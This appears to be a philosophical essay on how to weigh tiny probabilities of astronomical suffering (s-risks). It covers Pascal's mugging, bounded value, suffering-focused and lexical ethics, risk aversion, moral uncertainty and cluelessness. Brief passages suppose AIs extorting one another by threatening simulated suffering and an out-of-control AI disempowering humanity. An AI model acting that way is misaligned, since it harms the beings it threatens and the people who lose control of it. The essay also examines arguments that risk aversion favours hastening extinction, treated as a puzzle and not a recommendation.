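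But the balance has to be almost exact. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, a difference in probability of one in a quadrillion between the two shops is worth ten lives. Balfour's stranger points out that being able to tell a story about each shop does not make the stories equally plausible, and that "even the smallest difference in probability" is enough to decide the matter. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of the risks Balfour describes do balance, but they leave the argument for another occasion. Their reply is strongest when a person knows of nothing that favours either side, as with the two strangers in the alley.

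For s-risks, whether a small chance of preventing harm is offset by a similar chance of causing it depends on the project. Checking an AI's training code for sign errors is more likely to prevent a reversed-sign failure than to cause one, so it has no obvious offsetting risk. Campaigning for concern about insects may be more evenly balanced, if Tomasik is right that it could make such a failure worse.

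### Long shots and fantasies

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek asks why two offers with the same expected value seem so different. In the first, a shifty man asks for some pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the second, a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children asks for the same amount and promises to give the children their medicine if Los Angeles has snow at sunrise one week later. Kaczmarek would pay the warlord but not the man. A person who maximises expected value must treat the two offers alike, and a threshold below which probabilities are ignored could exclude an offer like the warlord's because it is so unlikely to succeed.

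Kaczmarek suggests that the difference lies in how much people would have to change their picture of the world. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits what people know about weather, whereas magic that works across dimensions fits nothing they know. On this view, people may ignore *outlandish* possibilities, which are those that could happen only if an account of the world they have hardly any confidence in were true. They must not ignore a possibility merely because one respectable theory rules it out. For example, if a physicist has equal confidence in two theories of gravity, it would be wrong to switch on a device that would destroy the world under one theory and do nothing under the other.

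This explains the two reactions well and supports Daniel's claim that s-risks are unlike Pascal's wager. A person who gives a 20% probability to theories on which software can suffer cannot call digital suffering outlandish, so preventing it is more like betting on snow. Someone who gives those theories a one-in-a-billion probability might be entitled to ignore the scenarios that depend on them. But that brings the threshold back in another form, because Kaczmarek's rule needs a level of confidence below which an account of the world no longer matters.

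Kaczmarek also admits a problem with merely *permitting* people to ignore fantasies. Given two equally unlikely fantastic bets, one with double the reward of the other, a person could ignore the better bet and take the worse. Requiring people to ignore both would solve this. But neither rule clearly helps with Balfour's pub, because a brewery that makes vaccines and falls £2 short on its bill is ludicrous but breaks no law of nature.

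### Refusing to reward threats

People who always pay muggers will meet more muggers. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend warns Pascal that a gang is looking for people who maximise expected value and will rob him again tomorrow. Pascal decides to choose a plan now and bind himself to it. This doesn't help, because for each mugger he might meet, the plan with the highest expected value is to accept any large enough offer. A separate reason for caution is that his estimates may be mistaken. Allowing for this changes how large an offer must be but never protects him from every offer.

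However, Pascal's calculation takes the number of muggers as given. A policy of refusal could reduce that number, and might then have the higher expected value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that paying attracts 1,000 people who could carry out a terrible threat, and that 1% of them do so even after receiving the money. Paying then leads to ten disasters. If refusing deters all but five of these people, and those five carry out their threats, it leads to five. Refusing is then better however bad each disaster is, because the severity multiplies both totals equally. But if twenty people could not be deterred, refusing would lead to twenty disasters, and paying would be better. The case for refusal therefore depends on how threateners respond, and a firm policy won't deter anyone who doesn't know about it or doesn't care.

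This reasoning applies to only some s-risks, mainly those in which one AI threatens to create suffering in order to extort something from another. Refusing to give in to threats does not prevent accidents such as bugs, and it does not deter an AI that runs simulations containing suffering to gain information, because that AI is not trying to influence anybody.

Russell similarly distinguishes muggers, who name whatever reward will make the calculation come out in their favour, from people doing their best to estimate how much good they could do. Bostrom's estimate of how many minds a star could support is an honest attempt, even if it turns out to be wrong.

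### A limit on how bad things can be

One can also limit the stakes instead of setting aside tiny probabilities. If there is a limit to how bad the world can be, and extra victims only bring the world closer to it, the mugger cannot make up for a tiny probability by naming a larger number of victims. Kosonen points out that the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which economists and philosophers use to define rational choice, already imply such limits.

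As an illustration, let the badness of n victims be

n ÷ (n + 1,000,000,000)

On a scale where badness can approach but never reach 1, one victim might have a badness of about a billionth and a billion victims a badness of ½. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²⁵ victims is then about a thousandth as bad as one certain victim, so it hardly matters. But a one-in-twenty chance of 10²⁵ victims is as bad as about 53 million certain ones. Someone who accepts such a limit would therefore still have reason to worry about s-risks if they thought them fairly likely.

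The result depends on where the limit starts to take effect. If 10²⁵ replaces the billion in the formula, the one-in-a-trillion chance becomes as bad as about five trillion certain victims. The axioms don't determine which figure to use, so this approach has the same difficulty as choosing a threshold.

Its other drawback is that beyond a certain point more victims make almost no difference. With the original formula, adding a single victim to an otherwise happy world matters ten million times more than going from 10²⁵ victims to 10³⁵. Kosonen gives an example from Beckstead and Thomas in which someone chooses between two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads creates a large number of unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. In the second, heads creates far more unhappy lives and tails gives two people lollipops. If badness has a limit and the unhappy lives in the first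 gamble already come close to it, the second gamble is better, because the extra lollipop outweighs all the extra misery.

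## How suffering-focused and other ethical views weigh the same small risk

Two people can agree on every probability and on whether tiny probabilities count, yet disagree about s-risks because they value happiness and suffering differently. A choice between two options, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters.

- Option A lowers the risk of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. If humanity survives, it has a good future worth G.
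- Option B has a one-in-a-million chance of replacing a terrible future, whose badness is S, with an empty one.

If an empty future counts as 0, the expected gain is G ÷ 10,000 from option A and S ÷ 1,000,000 from option B, so option B is better only if S is more than 100 times G.

| View | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism, with S equal to G | G ÷ 10,000 | G ÷ 1,000,000 | A, by a factor of 100 |
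| Suffering counts a thousand times as much as happiness | G ÷ 10,000 | G ÷ 1,000 | B, by a factor of 10 |
| Only suffering counts, and the good future contains none | 0 | S ÷ 1,000,000 | B |
| Only suffering counts, and the good future contains some | Less than 0 | S ÷ 1,000,000 | B, and A does harm |

The views in the first two rows differ only in how much weight they give suffering. But a classical utilitarian could also prefer B if, for example, they expect the terrible future to contain a thousand times as many minds as the good one, or think the worst pain is a thousand times as intense as the greatest pleasure. They would then disagree with other classical utilitarians about facts, not values.

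The third row will seem strange to anyone who thinks extinction would be a tragedy, as Magnus Vinding once did. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, he recalls reasoning that death is bad because it means less conscious life, so failing to create a happy person must be bad for the same reason. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated wishes it involves. People who are never born have neither, so an empty universe contains nothing bad. On this view, A can still be worthwhile because it may save people alive today from a painful death, but the billions of years that might follow add nothing to its value.

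Those years may even count against it. In his *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Vinding asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the extreme and unending suffering of trillions of beings. A very large civilisation might contain that much suffering even if nearly everyone in it were happy. If the good future has 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ miserable ones, A adds 10²¹ miserable beings in expectation. For a person who gives suffering a thousand times as much weight as happiness, the happy beings would still far outweigh the miserable ones. But that person would consider the future bad overall if more than one being in 1,001 were miserable, and A would then do harm by their standards too.

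The comparison assumes that A doesn't affect the chance of the terrible future. If that future would contain 10³⁵ miserable beings and A also lowered its chance by slightly more than one in a million, even someone who cares only about suffering would prefer A. Research that helps people keep control of AI might have both effects. So people with opposite values can sometimes support the same project, although they would disagree about which of its effects mattered.

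### When no happiness can make up for extreme suffering

On some views, no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. In 1973 a gas explosion burned two thirds of Dax Cowart's skin and killed his father. Doctors treated him for ten months, although he repeatedly asked to die. He later became a lawyer, married and considered his life happy, but he still thought that no happiness could compensate for what he had gone through. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding argues that we should accept such judgements. He concludes that if people find, even for a moment, that nothing could outweigh their suffering, then preventing such suffering should come before everything else.

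Someone in agony may judge that nothing could outweigh their suffering. One objection to giving this judgement priority, as Vinding's principle does, is that another person might experience a pleasure so great that they judge it worth any amount of suffering. The two judgements cannot both be right, and Vinding sides with the people who are worst off. He also doubts that such pleasures exist. A second difficulty is that the person in agony may disagree with their own judgement a year later, and Vinding's principle still gives priority to the judgement made in agony.

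The principle is a lexical view, which holds that no amount of lesser goods or harms can outweigh extreme suffering. Vinding accepts that a split second of suffering that the victim finds impossible to outweigh is worse than any duration of suffering that is intense but not quite as bad. Many people will find that hard to believe. He adds that the comparison hardly ever comes up in practice, because anyone who suffers intensely for long enough will probably find the suffering unbearable at some point.

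Lexical views can lead to extreme conclusions about risk without the enormous numbers that negative fanaticism requires. On a lexical view that gives weight to every probability, a one-in-a-trillion chance that one person will suffer extremely is worse than a billion certain headaches.

However, almost every action has some chance of causing or preventing extreme suffering. Suppose someone can either cure a billion headaches or remove that one-in-a-trillion risk. Nobody can tell from the outside exactly how bad each headache is. If one in ten million is unbearable, curing them all prevents 100 cases of extreme suffering, while removing the risk prevents a trillionth of a case on average. A person with a lexical view should therefore cure the headaches, as almost everyone else would.

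Vinding's *Lexical priority to extreme suffering — in practice* (2022) makes the same point with animals. In its example, we can help either a billion small animals of a kind that has a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering, or a million larger animals of a kind that has a 51% chance. Treating the 10% as 0 and the 51% as certainty would be a mistake. The expected number of animals capable of extreme suffering is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second, so helping the small animals does nearly 200 times as much expected good. Even if there is a sharp line between mild and extreme suffering, in practice we compare probabilities and expected amounts, which differ by degree.

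This also answers the objection, which Vinding attributes to Michael Huemer, that lexical views would have us devote all our resources to an implausibly narrow range of actions. Preventing extreme suffering requires knowledge, cooperation and competent institutions, and other problems become more urgent once enough people work on the most urgent one. But on this answer, ordinary goods are valuable only as means to preventing extreme suffering. If curing headaches made extreme suffering very slightly more likely overall, a strict lexical view would still forbid curing them.

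Vinding uses expected value as an important guide, but not the only one, because it can mislead people whose probabilities are unreliable. He also describes a view weaker than the lexical one. It holds that a vast amount of mild suffering could in theory be worse than extreme suffering, but that the future will probably contain so much extreme suffering that no physically possible number of headaches could outweigh it. In nearly all real cases, people with either view would set the same priorities.

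### Does most expected suffering come from the worst outcomes?

People who want to reduce suffering still have to decide whether to concentrate on the worst futures. One argument for doing so is that the harm from wars and natural disasters is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events cause much of it. If future suffering follows the same pattern, a few unlikely catastrophes might account for most of it.

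How much the largest possible catastrophes contribute to the expected number of victims depends on how quickly the probability falls as the number of victims rises. If a catastrophe with ten times as many victims is always ten times less likely, every size contributes equally to the expected total. If it is only five times less likely, each tenfold increase in size doubles the contribution, and the largest possible catastrophes account for about half of the total. If it is twenty times less likely, smaller catastrophes contribute more. Nobody has the data to tell which pattern fits s-risks.

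The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* uses familiar examples to argue that even a heavy tail would not justify concentrating on a few scenarios.

| Distribution | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|
| Income in the United States, 2019 | The top 1% earned about 6% of the total, and it took about the top 20% to reach half |
| Wealth in the United States, 2007 | The top 1% owned 35%, and the next 4% owned 27% |
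| Words in a large collection of American English | 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, made up half of the text |

Even in the most extreme case, 135 words make up half of the text. If half of all expected suffering came from 135 sources, someone who worked on only three or four would miss most of it. A broad measure, such as persuading more people to care about suffering, might reduce many of these risks a little and do more good than a narrow measure that greatly reduced one. People may also be wrong about which scenarios are worst, and the more speculative their ranking is, the riskier it is to work only on the scenarios at the top.

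These are good reasons not to infer a narrow strategy from the shape of a distribution, but they do not show that broad measures work better. That depends on how much each measure would reduce the risks. The essay's examples are also much less extreme than some s-risk scenarios. The richest people have perhaps millions of times the wealth of an ordinary person, whereas a catastrophe with 10³⁵ victims would be ten billion times larger than one with 10²⁵.

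### Caring about suffering without being a fanatic

Suffering-focused ethics says what makes an outcome bad, and fanaticism says how to treat a tiny chance of it. Nothing in the first requires the second. To see how they combine, consider two more choices:

- *Hope*: either spare ten billion people from torture for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating 10³⁵ happy lives.
- *Threat*: either accept the torture of ten billion people for certain, or run a one-in-a-trillion risk of 10³⁵ people being tortured.

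In both, the tiny chance involves 10²³ lives in expectation, ten trillion times as many as the certain outcome. The table is based on the assumptions that classical utilitarians consider a happy life as good as a tortured life is bad, and that the cautious people ignore any chance below one in a billion.

| Person | Hope | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian who maximises expected value | Takes the chance of happy lives | Accepts the certain torture |
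| Classical utilitarian who ignores tiny chances | Spares the ten billion | Runs the risk |
| Person who counts only suffering and maximises expected value | Spares the ten billion | Accepts the certain torture |
| Person who counts only suffering and ignores tiny chances | Spares the ten billion | Runs the risk |

The classical utilitarian in the first row makes the fanatical choice both times. The person in the third row makes it only once, because the prospect of happy lives doesn't tempt them. The person in the last row cares only about suffering but doesn't let remote possibilities of it decide what to do. People with lexical views can ignore tiny chances in the same way, but they then face the usual problems with probability discounting.

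Suffering-focused ethics is still connected to worry about s-risks. In the choice between A and B, giving suffering a thousand times more weight has the same effect as making B a thousand times more likely to succeed. A person who gives suffering that weight will therefore work on risks that a classical utilitarian with the same beliefs considers too improbable to prioritize, but this doesn't commit them to fanaticism.

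### Can aversion to risk favour extinction?

People also differ in how cautious they are. Most would rather have 30 extra years of healthy life for sure than a 50% chance of 100, although the gamble averages 50 years. They may be giving more weight to the bad result, even if they value later years as much as earlier ones.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies this attitude to the future of humanity. Longtermists believe that the most urgent priorities are to give humanity a long future and make it a good one. Pettigrew accepts their values, but replaces expected value with a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and uses a function, r, that gives less weight to the chance of doing well. With r(p) = p^1.5, for example, a 50% chance of at least a certain result counts as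 about 35%. The weight of each outcome is

r(chance of doing at least that well) − r(chance of doing better)

Pettigrew's model has four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of life at an extraordinary level of happiness. The last column gives the weights calculated from r(p) = p^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten billion very happy people at a time, for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
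| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | About 1.5% |
| Ten billion miserable people at a time, for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one, so a person who maximises expected value should want humanity to survive. But a cautious person gives the miserable future nearly five times the weight of the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely in the same proportion, so for the cautious person the added risk of misery outweighs the added chance of happiness. Pettigrew concludes that such a person should prefer a charity that works towards a peaceful end to humanity over one that tries to prevent extinction.

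Caution alone reverses the conclusion, even when suffering has no special importance and the worst future is exactly as bad as the best one is good. Moderate caution is enough, because with these numbers the conclusion reverses at an exponent of about 1.4.

Pettigrew also gives a reason for people who are not cautious themselves to reach the same conclusion. In Pettigrew's example, a mountaineer leading a roped group must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. If some of them would rather turn back, it seems wrong to risk their lives. The future of humanity affects a great many people, most of whom are probably averse to risk, so we should perhaps be cautious on their behalf. Pettigrew does not recommend acting on the conclusion. Many readers will take it as proof that one of the assumptions is wrong, and Pettigrew leaves open which one.

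The result depends on the values assigned to each future. If art, knowledge and other achievements made the happy future three times as valuable without making the miserable one any worse, a person with an exponent of 1.5 would want humanity to survive. The result also depends on counting the miserable future's one-in-ten-million chance. Someone who ignored every chance below Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 would ignore that future but still count the happy one.

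Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, raise a more practical objection. Someone who fears a miserable future can try to prevent dictatorship, war or factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a good one than to an empty one. Trying to hasten extinction could also make a miserable future more likely. People will not all agree to stop having children, so only violent or destructive means could work, and if those failed, the survivors would live in a worse world.

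They also doubt that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. The mountaineer may have a duty to turn back simply because it is wrong to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This explanation also fits cases where nobody could be harmed. For example, it seems fine to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its cash value, even if the friend might be cautious.

It may be impossible to adopt future people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a woman can have a child in her twenties, who will be either very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait until her thirties and have a different child, who will certainly be fairly satisfied but will grow up to love risk. If she has the first child, that child's attitude favours having waited. If she waits, the second child's attitude favours having taken the gamble. Either way, adopting her child's attitude implies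 that she should have chosen differently. Mogensen argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* for a related problem: no known way of combining different people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when the number of people can vary.

These objections don't affect the first part of the argument, since a person may be averse to risk without adopting that attitude from anyone else. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that aversion to risk can conflict with aversion to suffering. In their example, there is a 30% chance that civilisations everywhere turn into dystopias and a 70% chance that they turn into utopias. Humanity can die out now, or wait to see whether it can reach another planet and prevent a civilisation from arising there. There is a 50% chance that this is possible. If humanity waits, it will still die out afterwards.

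Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia on the other planet, from 30% to 15%, so anyone who wants to prevent suffering should wait. But if a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100, a cautious person with r(p) = p² prefers dying out now, valued at −2, to waiting, valued at −15.5. This is because waiting also halves the chance of a utopia, which cuts the weight of that chance to a quarter under this rule.

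### Exposing some people to extreme harm for the benefit of others

Every view so far has compared totals, but it may also matter who bears a risk and who gains from it. A driver taking a badly injured person to hospital may be right to drive faster than usual, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians. It would be wrong to endanger them by the same amount to make a passenger's pleasant evening more pleasant, and most people would think so without calculating anything.

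Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, uses such cases to assess efforts to prevent extinction and create a happy future. He draws on the ethics of risk, which studies when people may expose others to danger. A risk is harder to justify if the possible harm is extreme, if the people exposed to it have not consented, or if someone else decides and someone else benefits. It is especially hard to justify if the benefit is "pure", meaning it adds something good without relieving anything bad.

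Settling space to create vast numbers of happy beings has all of these features. The possible harm is astronomical suffering, and future beings cannot consent to it. The victims would also not be the people who might have benefited, because a terrible future and a wonderful one would have different inhabitants. Knutsson concludes that people who want to prevent extinction or create a happy future should generally choose measures that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least don't increase it.

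This reasoning favours option B over option A without relying on enormous numbers, because A keeps open a future in which some people would suffer terribly so that others could be happy, while B creates no one who might suffer. It also isn't fanatical, because a risk with all these features is hard to justify but not impossible. The injured person's need justifies a small danger to pedestrians.

There are two ways to resist the conclusion. First, preventing extinction also prevents the deaths of everyone now alive, so it prevents a harm as well as creating benefits. Knutsson agrees that those deaths would matter, but he would treat them like any other mass death, so that ten billion deaths are worse than ten million only because there are more of them. Second, someone who prevents extinction may not impose a risk on later generations in the way that a reckless driver imposes one on pedestrians.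 Knutsson suggests something similar about omissions: people who decide not to have a child may not be imposing the risks that the child would have reduced. But having a child does expose someone to a chance of extreme suffering without their consent, and most people think that is usually permissible. Anyone who agrees needs to explain why doing the same on a much larger scale would be wrong.

### Uncertainty about which view is right

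Few people are certain which of these views is correct. One natural response is to treat uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have developed this approach in detail. To evaluate an action, we would multiply how strongly each theory recommends it by the probability that the theory is true, then add up the results.

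Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that this recreates Pascal's mugging, with a moral theory in place of the mugger. Suppose someone is 99.999% confident in a moderate theory and 0.001% confident in an extreme one.

| | Moderate theory | Extreme theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 10 | 5 | About 10 |
| Second action | 5 | 1,000,000 | About 15 |

The person should take the second action, even though they are almost certain that the first is better. Any theory can determine the choice in this way if the stakes are high enough under that theory.

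The choice between A and B shows how easily this happens. Suppose someone divides their confidence between classical utilitarianism, with S equal to G, and a view that gives suffering a thousand times as much weight. B has the higher average once they give the second view a probability of about 10%. If the second view gives suffering a billion times as much weight, a probability of about one in ten million is enough.

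These results depend on how one compares the two theories. "Suffering counts a thousand times as much as happiness" could mean that suffering matters a thousand times more than classical utilitarians think, or that suffering matters as much as they think and happiness a thousandth as much. Someone certain of the suffering-focused view would act the same way on either version. But on the second version, A's expected gain under that view falls from G ÷ 10,000 to G ÷ 10,000,000, while B's remains at G ÷ 1,000,000. B then has the higher average only if the person is more than 99% confident in the suffering-focused view. Neither facts about the world nor judgements about particular cases seem to settle which version to use.

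MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that whatever solves the problem of fanaticism for ordinary gambles will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts this, because several of the proposed solutions fail in the new setting:

- *A limit on value.* A person can believe that there is a limit to how bad things can get. But they can hardly be certain of it, and a theory without a limit will dominate the average even if they give it only a small probability.
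- *Ruling out what we know to be false.* We may know that the mugger has no magic powers. We do not know that every moral theory with enormous stakes is false, and some of them have serious defenders.
- *Giving every theory an equal say.* We could rescale the theories so that none can claim to have more at stake than the others. This removes the fanaticism, but also the reason for averaging, which was to take account of how much each theory says is at stake.

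A person could instead put a limit on the final calculation, so that each additional unit at stake under a theory counts for less. Baker thinks this is plausible but has drawbacks. Suppose one theory has a 49% chance of being true and puts 100,000 units at stake, while its rival has a 51% chance and puts 10,000 at stake. If the limit is 100, both amounts count as about 100, so the person follows the rival even though ten times as much is at stake under the first theory. The person must also be certain that this is the right way to deal with moral uncertainty, since otherwise the same problem arises when they weigh this method against others.

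The limit has another problem when applied to s-risks. It makes people cautious about gains but willing to risk an enormous catastrophe to avoid a certain, modest harm. People who think we should be especially careful about the worst outcomes therefore can't use caution to justify the limit.

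## Whether such uncertain estimates can guide action

People need a probability estimate whether they give tiny probabilities full weight or ignore those below a threshold. For s-risks, many can offer only a range, which may span several powers of ten.

### Means and medians

Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of an s-risk could lie anywhere from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² and spreads their confidence evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each factor of ten gets a sixth of it. The median is 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The mean is

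(10⁻² − 10⁻⁸) ÷ ln(10⁶) ≈ 0.01 ÷ 13.8 ≈ 0.0007

which is about 7 in 10,000, some seventy times higher than the median.

For a single decision, the mean risk is the figure to use. If nine of ten identical-looking switches are harmless and the tenth has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, flipping one at random carries a risk of 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. This is the mean risk across the switches, whereas the median is zero and would wrongly imply that the flip is safe.

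The forecaster can therefore call the risk "probably tiny", since there is a five in six chance that it is below 1 in 1,000, and still have to act as if it were about 1 in 1,400. Two people who seem to disagree about s-risks may just be describing different points in the same distribution. Whether a threshold applies can also depend on whether one uses the median or the mean, because the median here is below Buffon's 1 in 10,000 and the mean is above it.

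The mean depends almost entirely on the top of the range. In the example, the highest factor of ten supplies 90% of it.

| Range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² | 1 in 100,000 | About 7 in 10,000 |
| 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻² | 1 in 100 billion | About 2 in 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹ | About 1 in 30,000 | About 6 in 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 in a million | About 1 in 90,000 |

Arguments that the risk might be extremely small therefore do little to lower the mean estimate. Even a 50% chance that the true figure is 10⁻⁶⁰ would only halve it. A sceptic has to show that the higher estimates are wrong, though people who worry about s-risks also have to justify those estimates.

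*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI, draws a more optimistic lesson from a similar spread. Its author asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps towards an out-of-control AI permanently disempowering humanity, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. The author then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six together and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, roughly 5% were 50% or higher, and the geometric mean was 1.6%.

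Low answers have this effect because high ones cannot make up for them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and the sixth step cannot raise that even if it is certain. The author concludes that the risk is probably below 3%, and gives 1.6% as the best estimate.

The simulation supports the first conclusion much better than the second. When steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the simple mean stays close to its starting value, as the author acknowledges. A geometric mean can be far lower than the probability a person should act on. For example, someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 50% or one in a million should put the chance of disaster at 25%, although the geometric mean is about 7 in 10,000.

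The author also warns that the method fails if the steps are correlated. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening. If their chances are independent, the average chance that both steps happen is 25%, but if their chances are always both high or both low, it is 41%. The steps towards an s-risk may well be similarly linked.

The essay's practical advice still holds despite these problems. It recommends finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, because the two call for different strategies. For s-risks, evidence about whether simple software can suffer might narrow the range of estimates more than further guesses about the total would.

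### Probabilities with and without a model

Because the highest estimates matter so much, their basis matters too. An engineer may give a one-in-a-million chance of failure based on thousands of tests. Someone else may give the same number because they can't rule an event out and anything lower feels overconfident. The lower estimate in the debate about reversed-sign failures came partly from this second kind of reasoning, and the person who gave it thought nobody should act on it.

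There is a good argument for that advice. Someone who chooses a probability out of caution would give the same number to almost any story they could not refute, and that number cannot be right for all of them. If two million mutually exclusive stories each had a one-in-a-million chance, their total probability would be 2, which is impossible because it cannot exceed 1. At least half of them must be less likely than that, but caution alone gives no way to tell which. It also gives no reason to favour one action over its opposite. If it is overconfident to say that a donation has less than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a cosmic catastrophe, it is just as overconfident to say the same about its chance of causing one.

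Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, has similar doubts about an argument that we must give some probability to someone one day playing a paradoxical gamble with the value of the future. We may know that nobody will play it. It also may not be overconfident to rule out a particular gamble over outcomes, even if it is overconfident to rule out any possible outcome. Wilkinson puts more trust in an argument based on a model of how civilisation might spread, although that model is speculative too.

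Caution is sometimes justified, because an argument for a tiny probability may contain a mistake. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at 10⁻¹². If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, and the risk is 1 in 100 in that case, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000. But this works only if there is some reason to think the risk would be as high as 1 in 100. If that figure is another guess made for fear of overconfidence, the overall estimate is no better supported than the guess.

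Estimates of s-risk are better grounded than the cautious person's number but less well grounded than the engineer's. They rest on mechanisms that could cause astronomical suffering, such as an AI running simulations to get information, and knowing the mechanism helps people see which actions would make the outcome less likely. However, the probability of each step is mostly a judgement. Nobody has measured whether the top of the range should be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and in the table above that choice changes the mean by a factor of nearly seventy. A rough estimate with a mechanism behind it deserves some weight, but people should not decide how to spend their careers based on a number that only reflects someone's refusal to go any lower.

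### When no single number seems right

The forecaster could also have spread their confidence evenly on an ordinary scale, which would give a mean of 0.5% instead of 0.07%. If the evidence favours neither spread, choosing one mean seems arbitrary. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues against always choosing one. On this view, a belief can be indeterminate. An imprecise probability represents such a belief by a range, or by a set of probability distributions, without preferring any of them.

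Each option then has a range of expected values. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* describes a common rule for choosing between options, the *maximality rule*. A person following it prefers option A to option B only if A has the higher expected value under every probability distribution in the set, and may choose any option that no other option beats in this way.

Suppose a project would certainly remove an s-risk that has a probability somewhere between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² and would have 10²⁵ victims. In expectation, the project would spare between 10¹⁷ and 10²³ victims. If the alternative is to spare ten billion people for certain, the project is better even at the lowest probability, so the millionfold uncertainty about the risk doesn't affect the choice.

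Now suppose the project might either lower or raise the probability by up to one in a trillion. In expectation, it could spare or add up to ten trillion victims. The maximality rule no longer ranks it above or below sparing the ten billion, or even doing nothing. So for people who count enormous stakes in full, not knowing the direction of an effect is a much bigger problem than not knowing the size of the risk.

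In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would never have imprecise probabilities. Suppose someone puts the probability of a claim somewhere between 10% and 80%. One bet pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so the person may turn down both, even though taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

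The person could avoid this by treating the two bets as parts of one plan, though Elga finds no satisfactory rule that requires it. A related argument relies on money pumps, and DiGiovanni replies that it assumes a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. These arguments give a reason to want a precise probability for an s-risk, but no way to choose one.

### Cluelessness

In this debate, cluelessness means having no view on which action has the better long-run effects. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times, are clueless in this sense. To prefer one action on those grounds, they would need to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. DiGiovanni thinks their understanding of the consequences is too coarse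 to support that expectation, because they are unaware of many possible outcomes and can describe others only vaguely.

DiGiovanni argues against assuming that unforeseen good and bad effects cancel out, as Pascal's stories about the two shops do, because not knowing whether the effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance exactly. Discovering a new consideration should also change what people expect of the ones they have not yet found, which would upset any balance. People trying to improve the far future have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their view of a project, and they may find more.

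DiGiovanni thinks honesty and compassion can still guide people, so he does not conclude that nothing matters. What someone should do also depends on which part of the argument they reject. Someone who thinks it is enough to weigh the consequences they aren't clueless about should probably work on near-term problems. Someone who thinks it is always appropriate to act on a best guess about all consequences should search much harder for considerations that could reverse that guess.

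In the discussion under *Cluelessness*, one commenter argued that the problem makes no practical difference. If the argument for cluelessness is wrong, people should do whatever they thought best before, and if it is right, no other action has better expected consequences, so they might as well carry on. The reply is fairly strong for someone who cares only about consequences and is unsure whether the argument for cluelessness succeeds. It is weaker for someone with other moral commitments, because once the case from long-run consequences is in doubt, keeping a promise or helping someone in need nearby might count for more.

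Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, blames the maximality rule. Suppose an action might prevent a group of beings from being tortured for life but might instead add a nanosecond of torture. Because one end of the range is very slightly negative, the rule permits doing nothing. Vinding finds this implausible and proposes that one option can be better than another to some degree. When an action's expected value could be negative or positive, a simple measure of how much better it is than doing nothing is

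(lowest value + highest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

A range from −1 to 100 scores about 0.98, and a range from −100 to 100 scores 0. On this approach, uncertainty gradually weakens the case for an action.

Jesse Clifton, a judge in a contest for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, objected that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse their ranking under a more general version of this measure. Vinding gave an example with four ways of making a person's beliefs precise, in which the background is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1.

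| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
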